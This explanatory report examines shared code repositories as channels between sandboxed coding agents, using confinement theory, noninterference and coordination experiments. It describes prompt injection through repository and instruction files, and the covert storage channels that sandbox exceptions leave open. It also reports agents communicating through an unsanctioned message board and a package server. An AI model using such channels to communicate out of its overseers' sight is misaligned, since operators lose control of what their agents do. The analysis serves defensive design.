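# Shared code repositories as a channel between isolated AI agents

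## Coding agents, repositories and sandboxes

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and change code, often for long stretches without a person approving each step. Companies run many of these agents at once. As a precaution, they often give each one its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with little or no internet access. But the agents may all work on the same software, so they read from and write to the same code repository. One agent may later read what another wrote there, so the repository can carry notes, requests and instructions between agents that their operators intended to keep apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a similar case, in which agents communicated without permission through a server for software packages.

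### How a coding agent works

A language model takes a piece of text and produces a continuation. It stores nothing between calls, so a second program, the harness, creates the appearance of a conversation by storing the whole exchange and sending it to the model again with each call. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison reduces an agent to a model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see) and some tools, all run in a loop.

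A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as "read this file" or "run this command". The model cannot run anything itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the end of the text, and calls the model again with the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an answer that contains no request. MIT's *Agentic Coding*, a set of course notes, puts the core of such an agent at about 200 lines of code.

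*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a typical run. A user types "fix the failing tests", and the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and reruns the tests to check the fix. The model chooses each step based on what the last one returned, and a run can include dozens of steps.

The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in and produce at once. "Context" also refers to the text currently in the window. In Claude Code, that includes the conversation, file contents, command output and several kinds of standing instructions. As the window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early on. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, so the agent has information about previous work only if a person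 or an agent left a record where it can find it.

In this design, the user's request and the output of a tool end up in the same text. In Willison's worked example, the model calls a tool to get the weather in San Francisco, and the answer comes back in the user's turn of the conversation, labelled as a tool result. The label and the content help distinguish the result from a user's request, but the model does not receive instructions and information through separate channels.

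### One small change, from clone to merge

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a system that tracks changes to files. A Git repository is a folder that holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Teams usually publish a shared copy, called the remote, on a forge, which is a website that hosts repositories and adds tools for working on them together. GitHub is the most popular forge.

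Suppose a shop's software prints the day and month in the wrong order on invoices. A customer complains, and someone at the shop opens an issue, an entry on the forge that describes a fault or a requested change and has space for comments. A developer clones the repository, which copies it and its history to a laptop, and then creates a branch, a separate line of development that keeps half-finished edits out of the main version. After correcting the date format, the developer makes a commit, which Willison's *Using Git with coding agents* defines as a timestamped bundle of changes with an author and a message. The message here might be "Fix day and month order on invoices".

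So far all of this exists only on the laptop. The next command, push, sends the branch to the remote; GitHub's *About Git* shows the same sequence with real commands. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Its page gathers the description, the commits, the changed lines and the discussion in one place, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains. Opening the pull request also starts automated jobs, which are programs that the forge runs when something happens in the repository, most often to build and test the software. A colleague reads the changed lines and comments on one of them, asking for a test. The developer adds the test in a second commit and pushes again. Once the colleague approves and the jobs succeed, someone merges the pull request, and everyone who then clones or updates the main version gets the corrected invoices.

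The fix may be a single line of code, but it now comes with an issue, a branch name, two commit messages, a description and a review thread, all in ordinary language. Agents routinely read this material. Willison recommends starting a session by telling the agent to look at recent changes, which loads both the modified code and the commit messages into its context. A clone includes the history, so the agent can read old commits without a network connection. Git also has commands for rewriting the history, and Willison reports that agents use them well.

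Most programs depend on packages, which are ready-made components written by other people. Developers' tools download them from a server called a package repository, or registry, which is different from a code repository. PyPI is a registry for Python packages, and npm is one for JavaScript. Some organizations run an internal package server between their own machines and the public registries.

### Instruction files and prompt injection

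An agent has to learn a project's conventions anew each session, so many repositories contain an instruction file that the agent's software loads as guidance. The file is commonly named AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. According to the AGENTS.md website, more than 60,000 open-source projects use that format, and OpenAI's main repository had 88 such files, since large projects can put one in each subfolder. If two of them conflict, the one closest to the edited file takes precedence, and an explicit request from the user overrides them all.

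These files mostly contain mundane instructions. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, cites an instruction from the Kubo project to build the program with "make build" rather than the more obvious "go build", because only "make build" supplies some settings the program needs. An experienced programmer could easily get this wrong. It is less clear whether instruction files improve an agent's work overall. Kearns describes one experiment on 124 tasks in which the median running time was almost 29% lower for agents with an AGENTS.md, and another, by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which such files did not significantly raise the success rate and increased the cost. Gloaguen's team also examined the agents' individual steps and found that they generally followed specific instructions in the files, which suggests that the files affect how agents work whether or not they improve the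 code.

Coding agents usually load the entire instruction file into the context window at the start of a session, and that file is part of the repository. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that an agent running on Anthropic's servers receives the repository's CLAUDE.md because it comes with the clone, but does not receive a personal CLAUDE.md stored on the user's own computer. Anyone who can get a change merged into the repository can therefore change the standing instructions of the agents that work on it later.

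Instruction files contain text that the agent's operator wants it to follow. In a prompt injection, someone places unwanted instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. In a harmless example, a source file contains a comment asking any AI that reads it to end its summary with the word "marmalade". If a user who does not know about the comment asks an agent to summarize the file, and the summary ends with "marmalade", the injection has worked. The comment does not change how the program runs, because programming languages ignore comments. It affects the agent because the model receives it in the same text as the user's request.

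The comment could also have been in an issue, or in the README (the introductory page) of a package that the project depends on. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a page of the manual for its coding agent Codex, warns about both. Many injections fail, and researchers have measured how often they succeed. The marmalade comment and the line about "make build" are both sentences in a repository that tell an agent what to do. They differ in who wrote them and with what authority, and a model often has to guess at that from the text alone.

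### What a sandbox prevents

Coding agents used to ask for permission before almost every command. People tire of this and start clicking "approve" without reading. A sandbox replaces many of these prompts with fixed limits within which the agent can act without asking. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code.

That article divides the limits into two kinds. Filesystem isolation confines the agent to certain folders, so it cannot alter system files. Network isolation lets it connect only to approved servers, so it cannot send secrets elsewhere or download malicious software. Each depends on the other, because an agent with unrestricted network access could read a private key and send it away, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the sandbox to gain network access. For work in the cloud, providers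 go further and start each agent in its own container or virtual machine, which behaves more or less like a separate computer.

Sandboxes are meant to limit what an agent can do without relying on the model's good behavior, so the limits still apply if a prompt injection succeeds. Sandboxes vary in strength, however. GitHub cautions that the firewall around its Copilot agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its command tool, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

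A coding agent "without internet access" can usually still reach the forge, because most teams use the forge both to give the agent code and to get the result back. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, offers three levels of network access. Even at the lowest, which Amazon Web Services describes as the minimum for the sandbox to function, the agent can clone repositories and open and update pull requests. Claude Code's cloud sessions have a level named "None", but it doesn't affect traffic to GitHub, which takes a separate route. On that route, Anthropic never gives the agent the user's real GitHub credentials and lets it push only to the branch it is currently working on. Copilot's firewall always allows the addresses Copilot needs for GitHub.

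The second exception is for packages. An agent that cannot install a program's dependencies cannot run the program or test its changes. Copilot and Claude Code's cloud sessions let agents reach the common package repositories by default. Docker's *Policies* describes a ready-made rule set for its sandboxes that allows package managers and code hosts and blocks anything not on its list. Codex is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version installs packages during a setup phase with network access, and the agent then works offline unless the user enables network access.

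OpenAI took a third approach in its research environment and gave agents an internal package server instead of the public ones. Its technical report on the 2026 incident explains that this let agents install what they needed with less direct contact with the outside world and fewer breakdowns. These are sensible reasons, but all of these arrangements cover only what an agent and the outside world can do to each other, and leave out other agents behind the same exceptions.

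### Three agents and one repository

The rest of this report uses the example of a company that runs three agents on one repository, hosted on a forge. The bug-fixing agent takes issues and proposes corrections, the documentation agent keeps the manual in line with the code, and the reviewing agent reads pull requests and comments on them. Each agent has its own context window, its own task from the operator, and its own container, which can connect only to the forge and an internal package server. A person decides what to merge.

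Running several coding agents on one codebase is not unusual. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* shows a user starting three tasks at once on the same code: repairing an unreliable test, updating documentation and reorganizing some logging code. Each session runs on its own virtual machine. GitHub sells both an agent that writes code and one that reviews it. On a smaller scale, *How I Run Two AI Coding Agents on One Codebase* (Mopathi, 2026) recommends giving each agent its own branch and working folder, mainly to stop them from overwriting each other's files.

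On an ordinary day, the bug-fixing agent might clone the repository, correct the dates on the invoices and open a pull request. The reviewing agent reads the changed lines and the description, then comments that a test is missing. The bug-fixing agent reads the comment and adds the test. (Claude Code has an optional feature that watches a pull request and responds to new review comments and failed checks.) A person then merges the change. The documentation agent updates its copy of the repository, reads the recent commits and rewrites the page about invoices. The operator has given the three agents no tool for messaging each other, and their containers can't connect to one another.

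## What isolation means when agents share writable storage

The example company's three agents have network isolation, but they are not isolated from each other. Network isolation covers only connections to other machines, while isolation between agents requires that nothing one agent does changes what another agent observes. All three containers can reach the forge, so the agents can still read each other's work.

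Ordinary computers have the same gap. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how an operating system gives each running program its own memory and network ports, so two programs in one script cannot read each other's memory. But both can usually write to the disk, and one can open a file the other has saved.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of agent systems by five boundaries. One is between an agent and the actions it executes, and another is between agents. A sandbox mostly guards the first of these. The survey singles out shared memory as a high-risk surface between agents, because harmful text that enters it can take effect much later.

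*Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) sets a strict standard for isolation on a shared computer, requiring that each user see only behavior that a private machine could have produced. The documentation agent's view does not meet this standard, because on a private machine its repository would contain only the original code and its own commits, not the corrected invoices.

### Lampson's confinement problem

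The classic text on the subject, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data, for example to work out a company's taxes. The customer can stop the service from reading other files, but the service needs the tax data to do its job and might pass them on to its owner. Lampson calls preventing this the confinement problem.

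The service could leak the data to its owner in several ways, some more obvious than others. It could keep the data until the owner next calls it, write it to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could hide some of the data in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also open and close files, so that the owner learns a little by checking whether a file is in use. (Coding agents sometimes use lock files on a similar principle, though openly, to divide up work.) Or it could vary its load on the machine, so that another program can detect the slowdown.

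Lampson sorts the paths into three categories. Storage is anything the service can write and an outside program can read, immediately or later. Legitimate channels are outputs the service has to produce anyway, such as the bill. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. A code repository is storage in this sense, because one agent writes to it and another may read the result later.

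Lampson spends little time on storage because he thinks fairly simple techniques can prevent its misuse once the designers have found every kind of storage in the system. Course slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a similar judgment from Lipner in 1975, that closing storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency only slightly, while closing covert channels carries an unreasonable performance penalty. This makes sense for a tax program, since the customer never wanted the program and its owner to share a file. But storage is the difficult category for a team of coding agents, because the operator wants the documentation agent to read what the bug-fixing agent wrote, and cutting that connection would end the work.

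Lampson also worried about secrets getting out. The three agents have few secrets from each other because they all read the same code, so the operator has more reason to worry that one agent's text will change what another does. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep information between requests, uses the traditional names for these two concerns. Confidentiality means keeping sensitive data away from the wrong destinations, and integrity means keeping untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require more trustworthy inputs.

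Covert channels can leak secrets, and they can also let a user control a program that the user shouldn't be able to influence. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a manual from the US National Computer Security Center, gives the example of a program that prints checks. An untrusted user steers the program through a covert channel, and the company makes questionable payments even though no secret has leaked.

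### Noninterference

Nine years after Lampson's list of leaks, Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a single condition that does not require listing them. They model a system as a machine with a state. Users give it commands, which may change the state, and the state determines each user's output, which is what that user sees. A user can be a running program, including an agent. A history is the sequence of all commands since the start, each paired with the user who gave it.

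Take two agents, A and B. In slightly simplified notation, A does not interfere with B if, for every possible history w,

out(w, B) = out(w − A, B)

Here out(w, B) is what B sees after the history w, and w − A is the same history without A's commands. In words, B always sees what it would have seen if A had done nothing.

Let A be the bug-fixing agent and B the documentation agent. In the history w, A pushes the corrected date format and opens a pull request, a person merges it, and B updates its copy, looks at the latest commit, and sees "Fix day and month order on invoices". If we delete A's commands from w, the person has nothing to merge and B sees an older commit. The two outputs differ, so A interferes with B. One such history is enough to show interference, because the equation has to hold for every history.

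Noninterference is a strict condition. Goguen and Meseguer discuss a file that some commands can create, change or delete. Those commands interfere with a user if the user can ever see their effect on the file. To prevent this when the file did not exist at the start, the system must always show that user that it does not exist, whatever anyone has since written there.

Interference can also run in only one direction. Goguen and Meseguer call users "invisible" if they can see others but nothing they do has an effect the others can see. A group is isolated only if it doesn't interfere with the remaining users and they don't interfere with it.

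The formula holds B's own commands fixed and compares what B sees, so it requires no assumption about how a language model would respond to a text or whether it would respond the same way twice. Any difference in what B sees counts as interference, even if B ignores it.

### Permitted, covert and side channels

If A interferes with B, there is a channel from A to B. Whether anyone should object to that channel depends partly on what it is for.

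A permitted channel, also called an overt channel, is one that the designers intended. *Overt channel*, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a path designed for the authorized transfer of data. The reviewing agent uses a permitted channel when it comments that a test is missing.

NIST defines a *covert channel* as an unintended or unauthorized channel that lets two cooperating parties transfer information against the system's security policy without either exceeding its access rights. The term has widened since 1973, when Lampson used it only for effects such as machine load and put storage in a separate category. NIST's *covert storage channel* covers signals that one party writes to a storage location and another later reads.

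In a side channel, one party learns something without the other's cooperation, from a by-product of the other's work such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it draws. An agent that could tell from slow responses that another agent was running a large test would be using a side channel. The same slowdown would be a covert channel if the other agent ran the test in order to be noticed.

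Agents in a shared repository communicate mostly through permitted channels. The operator lets each agent write commits, descriptions and comments, and wants the others to read them. Agents can also use these channels in ways nobody planned. For example, the bug-fixing agent might add a line to a commit message asking the documentation agent to leave a certain page alone. This takes the same command and access rights as any other commit message, and anyone who opens the history can read it.

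Whether the line in the commit message also counts as covert communication depends on the company's rules. Gligor compares two policies for one system. A policy that forbids any flow between two programs makes every path between them illicit, while a policy that allows some messages in one direction authorizes some of those paths. The line fits NIST's definition of a covert storage channel if the company has forbidden its agents to send each other requests, but it violates no policy if the company has never considered the matter.

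Gligor also considers systems where users control access to their own files, and concludes that the notion of a covert channel is irrelevant there because a rogue program can leak information through shared files with legitimate requests. Similarly, there is little point in worrying about signals in the timing of an agent's commits to a repository while the agent can write whole paragraphs there.

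### The argument from shared storage

The case against calling such agents isolated has three premises:

1. Each agent can write something that another agent will read.
2. What an agent reads can change what it does.
3. Nothing between the writing and the reading removes that influence.

Therefore the agents are not isolated from one another, whatever their network settings.

Strictly, noninterference fails even without premise 2, since B's view differs once B reads the new text. Premise 2 makes the failure matter and also allows influence to travel further. If the reviewing agent acts on something it read, the effect can reach an agent that sees only the reviewing agent's comments.

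A network setting that blocked the code forge would close this channel, unless the agents shared a disk. It would also leave them with no way to deliver their work.

One agent's ability to write to shared storage does not mean that another will read the text, which is the obvious objection to premise 1. Claude Code's cloud sessions can push only to their current branch, and an agent may never look beyond the files its task requires. The objection is a good one for some pairs of agents. An agent that translates help pages might never read a line by one that tunes the database. But operators usually put agents on the same code because their work is connected, and the reviewing agent has the job of reading what the bug-fixing agent writes. Even the translator and the database agent are separated only by what they usually read. A search through the code or its recent history could show either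 agent the other's text.

Premise 2 doesn't require an agent to obey what it reads. It holds even if a well-trained model treats the repository's contents as information and resists orders in commit messages, as models do in many cases. For example, when the documentation agent reads that invoices now print the day first, it writes that in the manual. It has followed no instruction, yet its output has changed. An agent whose output never depended on the code would be useless for this work.

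The objection is stronger against a narrower claim, that reading can change which task an agent pursues. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called multi-CaMeL that passes trusted instructions between agents through one channel and data from tools through another, which keeps the data out of the context where the receiving agent takes its instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that every program in it obeys an information-flow rule. So agents can be built for which part of premise 2 is false, but an ordinary coding agent receives the request and the data in the same text.

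As for premise 3, a person at the company decides what to merge and can reject a commit that contains a strange request. But the reviewing agent reads pull requests before that decision. The person also approves most good changes, and those have influence too. For example, the corrected date format passes review and then changes the manual, as everyone wants. Review blocks some influences and allows others, and it could block them all only by rejecting every change.

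Lampson's remedy for channels that have to stay open is masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. For example, the customer calculates the bill from the seller's published terms, and the service can only accept it or refuse the job. In code review the roles are reversed: the agent writes the text and the person accepts or refuses it. To remove the channel by masking, the person would have to write the commit. Whether reviewers at least catch the harmful influences is an empirical question.

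For agents whose work is connected, then, the argument succeeds if "isolated" has its strict meaning.

### Degrees of isolation

This conclusion may be too crude, since few shared computers would pass such a strict test. Lampson called the rule of total isolation "quite impractical" and suggested limiting how much information covert channels can carry, as an easier alternative to blocking them. If its format were suitably restricted, the bill might carry only a few bits, or tens of bits. *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, describes the definition as elegant and natural but potentially difficult to apply to real systems. Jing and colleagues use "isolation" in a weaker sense that allows agents to send each other messages, as long as no message becomes an unverified control signal for the agent that receives it.

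A stray file name violates noninterference just as a page of instructions does, but an operator has to care about the difference. Limiting capacity doesn't help much with a repository, though. "Fix day and month order on invoices" has 35 characters, or 280 bits in the usual encoding, which is already well above Lampson's figure for the bill. The files themselves can run to thousands of lines. Any limit low enough to matter would stop the agents from delivering code.

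People have underestimated narrow channels before. On Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, an engineer recalls telling a colleague around 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, the colleague demonstrated two programs that passed typed phrases to each other at the speed of a teletype. The sender signalled only by reading or not reading certain pages of a public file.

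In a more theoretical reply, *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting how much information leaks need not limit the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one part of a record rather than another, but a strategic agent can pick the most damaging fact. For example, it can leak whether a person is likely to default on a loan with a single bit. The receiver has to know which question the bit answers, but shared background knowledge may make that clear without any message.

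Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity limits still work if the sender is not strategic, if the parties have no common idea of what to signal, or if the harm is spread over many bits. The argument is also about leaks, and a bug-fixing agent that writes about dates shows no sign of strategy. But the central point easily applies to influence too, because a reviewing agent's approval is one bit that may decide whether faulty code reaches customers.

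### Four hard cases

Suppose the documentation agent gets a read-only copy of the repository. If the copy was made before the other agents started and is never updated, neither side can affect the other through the repository. If the copy receives updates, the other agents interfere with the documentation agent but not the reverse, which makes the documentation agent "invisible" in Goguen and Meseguer's sense. But even reading can leave traces. In Lampson's example with busy files, the leaking program needs only permission to read, and the proposed fix is to let it continue on a copy while others write to the original. A Git clone already works roughly like that, but a forge that displayed the number of downloads would again let a reader pass a very small amount of information to others.

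Agents can still affect each other through branches that nobody merges. Merging determines what enters the main version, but a normal clone also fetches the other branches, and the forge lists them. If the bug-fixing agent creates a branch called "invoice-dates" and the documentation agent can see that it exists, the bug-fixing agent has changed what the documentation agent observes. To meet Goguen and Meseguer's condition, the forge would have to act toward the documentation agent as if the branch did not exist, as with the file in their example. Even an error message saying that the name was already in use would violate the condition. In practice, an unmerged branch probably has much less influence than a merged one, because fewer agents have a reason to open it.

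Successive sessions of an agent could be counted as one agent or as several. Lampson's rules for confinement begin by requiring a program to be memoryless, meaning that it cannot preserve information within itself from one call to the next. A coding agent that starts each session with an empty context and a new container seems to meet this requirement. But Lampson's example is a procedure that keeps no variables of its own between calls and also uses no global variables, which other parts of the program can reach. The repository works like a global variable, because Monday's session can leave a note in it for Tuesday's session to read. If each session counts as a separate user, Monday's session therefore interferes with Tuesday's. Most operators would welcome this continuity, but it is a problem for an operator who starts a new session to get a fresh opinion.

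Two copies of one model may act alike without any contact. Given the same bug in separate repositories, they might choose the same fix and even the same name for a new function. Noninterference still holds, because deleting everything one copy did would not change what the other observes. The similarity comes from their shared training, which is not part of the command history.

Models can agree to a substantial degree without communicating. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players who cannot communicate do well by making the same choice. In a typical game, two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match, which would happen 1% of the time if they chose at random. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, although people did clearly better on one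 of the two main sets of questions, where culture mattered more. Groups of models from the same family agreed considerably more often than mixed groups.

So isolated agents are not necessarily independent. If a company has two isolated copies of a model check the same code, their agreement may be closer to one opinion than two. Shared habits also strengthen Schroeder de Witt's point about narrow channels, because agents with the same habits can interpret a small signal the same way without arranging its meaning beforehand.

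### Counting the pairs

The arrangement of repositories determines how many agents can influence each other. If five agents all read and write one repository, each can influence the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, counting A's influence on B separately from B's influence on A. For n agents, the number of pairs is n × (n − 1), which grows roughly with the square of n. According to Greenblatt (2026), approximately 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board at OpenAI. For that many agents, the formula gives about 1.4 million pairs.

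If the five agents form a one-way chain, where each passes its work to the next and nothing comes back, the first agent can influence four others, the second three, the third two and the fourth one, which makes 10 pairs. Only four of these pairs are neighbors. The other six depend on the agents in between passing something on, and Goguen and Meseguer deliberately do not assume that they will. If the second agent wrote the same fixed sentence whatever it had read, the first could not influence the third through it.

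Two separate repositories, one with three agents and one with two, have 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 direct pairs, the lowest total of the three arrangements. If just one of the three agents also gets access to the second repository, the total rises to 12, and every agent can again influence every other, either directly or through the agent with access to both.

| Arrangement of five agents | Direct pairs | Direct and indirect pairs |
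|---|---|---|
| One shared repository | 20 | 20 |
| One-way chain | 4 | 10 |
| Two repositories, with three and two agents | 8 | 8 |
| The same two repositories, with one agent working in both | 12 | 20 |

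## How agents coordinate through a codebase on purpose

Operators often want their agents to influence each other, because agents that ignore one another may duplicate work or make incompatible changes. Overlapping work is common. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 79.4% of the 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, across 2,807 repositories, were open at the same time as another agent pull request. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports merging 716 pairs of concurrent changes. About 20% of pairs from the same coding product conflicted, compared with about 42% of pairs from different products, but the sample was not representative and the difference may be due to chance.

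### Traces and messages

In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" to explain how termites rebuild a nest. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) notes that each insect seems to work alone, yet the colony's work looks coordinated. Grassé proposed that the coordination comes from the nest. A termite comes across a certain arrangement of building material and adds to it, and the new arrangement prompts the next action, by the same termite or another. In the translation given in Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy*, the worker "does not direct his work, but is guided by it". Heylighen (2016) generalizes the principle in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, writing that work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates further work.

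A trace can also prompt the wrong action. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, with the end of each stage cueing the next. When an experimenter made a hole in the neck of an unfinished funnel, the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first, because the hole matched the cue that normally starts the sequence.

The sender of a direct message chooses who receives it, while a trace affects whoever finds it. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, point out that a file persists after an agent writes it, that many agents can read it in any order, and that it crosses process and credential boundaries that a message held in memory cannot. At the example company, a failing test is a trace that prompts the bug-fixing agent to repair the code, regardless of who wrote the test or why.

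Shared storage can also carry direct messages. In *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), agents in separate sessions write files that name a sender, a recipient and a status, and the recipient checks for new ones. Agents with a shared folder can therefore message each other even if their operator gives them no messaging tool.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In early 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler, a project he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Each agent ran in its own container without internet access and worked on its own clone of a shared Git repository. The agents had no messaging tool, and none was in charge.

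Each agent ran in a loop. When it finished a task, the harness started a new session in a fresh container, where the repository was the only record of earlier work. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed READMEs and progress files, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. Most agents chose their own tasks, usually the next most obvious problem, but Carlini gave a few agents standing roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

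The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a version of Linux that starts on three families of processors. It also compiles programs such as the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The compiler has limits. It relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one part of building Linux for x86 processors, because its own output for that part was too large. Its tools for the final steps of producing a program were still somewhat buggy, and it fails to compile some projects. Even with all optimizations on, it generates less efficient code than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked.

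The project shows that agents in separate containers without internet access can carry out a large joint task with a repository as their only link. It had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much more the 16 agents achieved than one could have with the same budget.

### How an agent claims a task

To avoid duplicate work, an agent in Carlini's project claimed a task by adding a small text file to a folder called "current_tasks". Suppose agents A and B both want to make the compiler parse "if" statements. The order of commands in this example follows a simplified version in UT Austin course slides.

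1. A and B both have the latest commit, X, and neither sees a claim on the task.
2. Each creates a file called "parse_if_statement.txt" in the folder and commits it to its own clone, where the other cannot see it.
3. A pushes first, and the shared branch moves from X to A's commit.
4. B pushes, and Git refuses, because B's commit builds on X and does not include A's.
5. B pulls the latest version, finds A's claim and chooses another task.
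6. A finishes the work, merges in whatever the others have done since, pushes the result and deletes the claim.

Git's manual explains the refusal in step 4 as protection against lost work. If the branch moved to B's commit, everyone would start building on a version without A's changes. So by default, Git only accepts a push that adds to what is already on the branch. One of two competing pushes always comes first, and the other agent has to fetch that commit before it can push.

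This makes a usable lock, but Git doesn't check which task a push claims. It would also have rejected B's push if A had claimed an unrelated task, and B would then have merged the two changes and pushed again. Git only ensures that A's claim reaches B's clone, so B still has to notice the claim and respect it. If the two claim files differ, for instance because each contains its agent's name, Git reports a merge conflict that B can hardly miss. If they are identical, Git merges them without a conflict, and B may carry on with the same task.

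The lock also depends on both agents pushing to the same branch. If each agent can push only to its own branches, as in Claude Code's cloud sessions, Git never rejects a push because another agent pushed first. The agents would have to check each other's branches for claims.

### When claims fail

A claim file stays in the repository until someone deletes it, even if the agent that wrote it has stopped. Carlini saw one agent accidentally kill the program that ran its own loop. If an agent stops this way after claiming a task, the others may avoid that task indefinitely because the file still marks it as taken.

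Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, had more trouble with locks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company's agents at first coordinated through a shared file, where each checked what the others were doing and claimed a task. Some agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Others failed while holding a lock, or changed the shared file without taking the lock at all. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

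Cursor then tried a rule close to Git's, under which a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Cursor finally succeeded by dividing the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them without coordinating with each other. Hundreds of workers could then push to one branch with few conflicts.

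Locks based on names can also fail when agents give the same problem different names. At the example company, one agent might claim "fix-invoice-dates" while another claims "use-european-date-format". Git treats these as unrelated files, so both agents rewrite the same function.

Carlini's agents began duplicating each other's work when they started compiling Linux. Until then, each agent could pick a different one of hundreds of failing tests. Linux was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, and having 16 agents no longer helped. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault was probably in the files the new compiler had compiled. Different agents could then work on different bugs.

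### Locks with and without a shared record

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how much locks help compared with a record of finished work. The experiment used grite, Sarkar's own tool, which stores tasks and claims inside a Git repository. Claims expire unless the agent renews them, which limits the damage from an agent that has stopped. The agents were short scripts, not language models, and the tasks were abstract units of work with no real code.

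Sarkar compared three setups. In the first, agents picked tasks freely. In the second, an agent had to lock a task before working on it. In the third, agents also checked a shared record and skipped tasks that another agent had completed. The results with 32 agents were as follows.

| Regime | Completions that repeated finished work | Conflicting edits | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
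| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks alone did not prevent most of the duplicated work. A lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but after the first agent finishes and releases the lock, a second agent with no record of the work can repeat it. In the compiler project, the finished code and passing tests served as that record.

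The main overhead Sarkar measured was refused lock requests. In a separate run with more competition for tasks, there were 128 cases of an agent being repeatedly refused with locks alone, compared with 12 when agents also had the shared record. Locks alone also led to 192 conflicting edits in that run, compared with 104 with no coordination, so only the combination of locks and the shared record did well in both runs.

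The agents were programmed to skip every task marked as complete, so the drop to 0% was almost guaranteed. A language model might overlook the record or misjudge whether two tasks are the same, and it would have to use tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to read the record. Sarkar acknowledges that the effects will differ in size for real agents. The comparison better shows why locks need a shared record than how much a company would save.

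### Messages, files and team size

Destefanis and Aste studied real language models in 1,902 runs of small Python tasks. The teams had up to eight agents in the main experiments and 16 in an extension, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, the agents held different parts of a specification and had to piece it together. In the other, each agent handled consecutive steps in a chain of calculations. The experimenters either forbade, allowed, or required the agents to coordinate through shared files.

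On the specification task, the average number of direct messages in one set of runs rose from 6.1 with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. On the chain task, messages grew roughly with the square of the team's size, as the number of pairs does. But each pair exchanged fewer messages in larger teams. On the specification task, each agent sent its teammate about three messages in a team of two, and sent each teammate an average of 1.27 in a team of eight. Much of the growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time, usually early in the run.

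On a longer chain with 16 steps, teams of four agents sent an average of 21.4 messages and teams of eight sent 47.0, but teams of 16 sent about the same number, 46.8. The largest teams mostly messaged everyone at once instead of one agent at a time.

Shared files offer a similar saving when an agent would otherwise repeat the same information to each of the others, because it can write the information once for all of them to read. On the specification task, requiring agents to use files reduced the tokens they wrote by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight. On the chain task, the same rule increased tokens by about 17% with four agents and 10% with eight, because the agents already passed their results along in files and the rule only added more writing.

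In other teams, worker agents rarely message each other. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), workers with a messaging tool mainly reported to the agent leading the team. They sent each other at most 0.7 messages per task, and instructing them to collaborate raised this only to 1.0.

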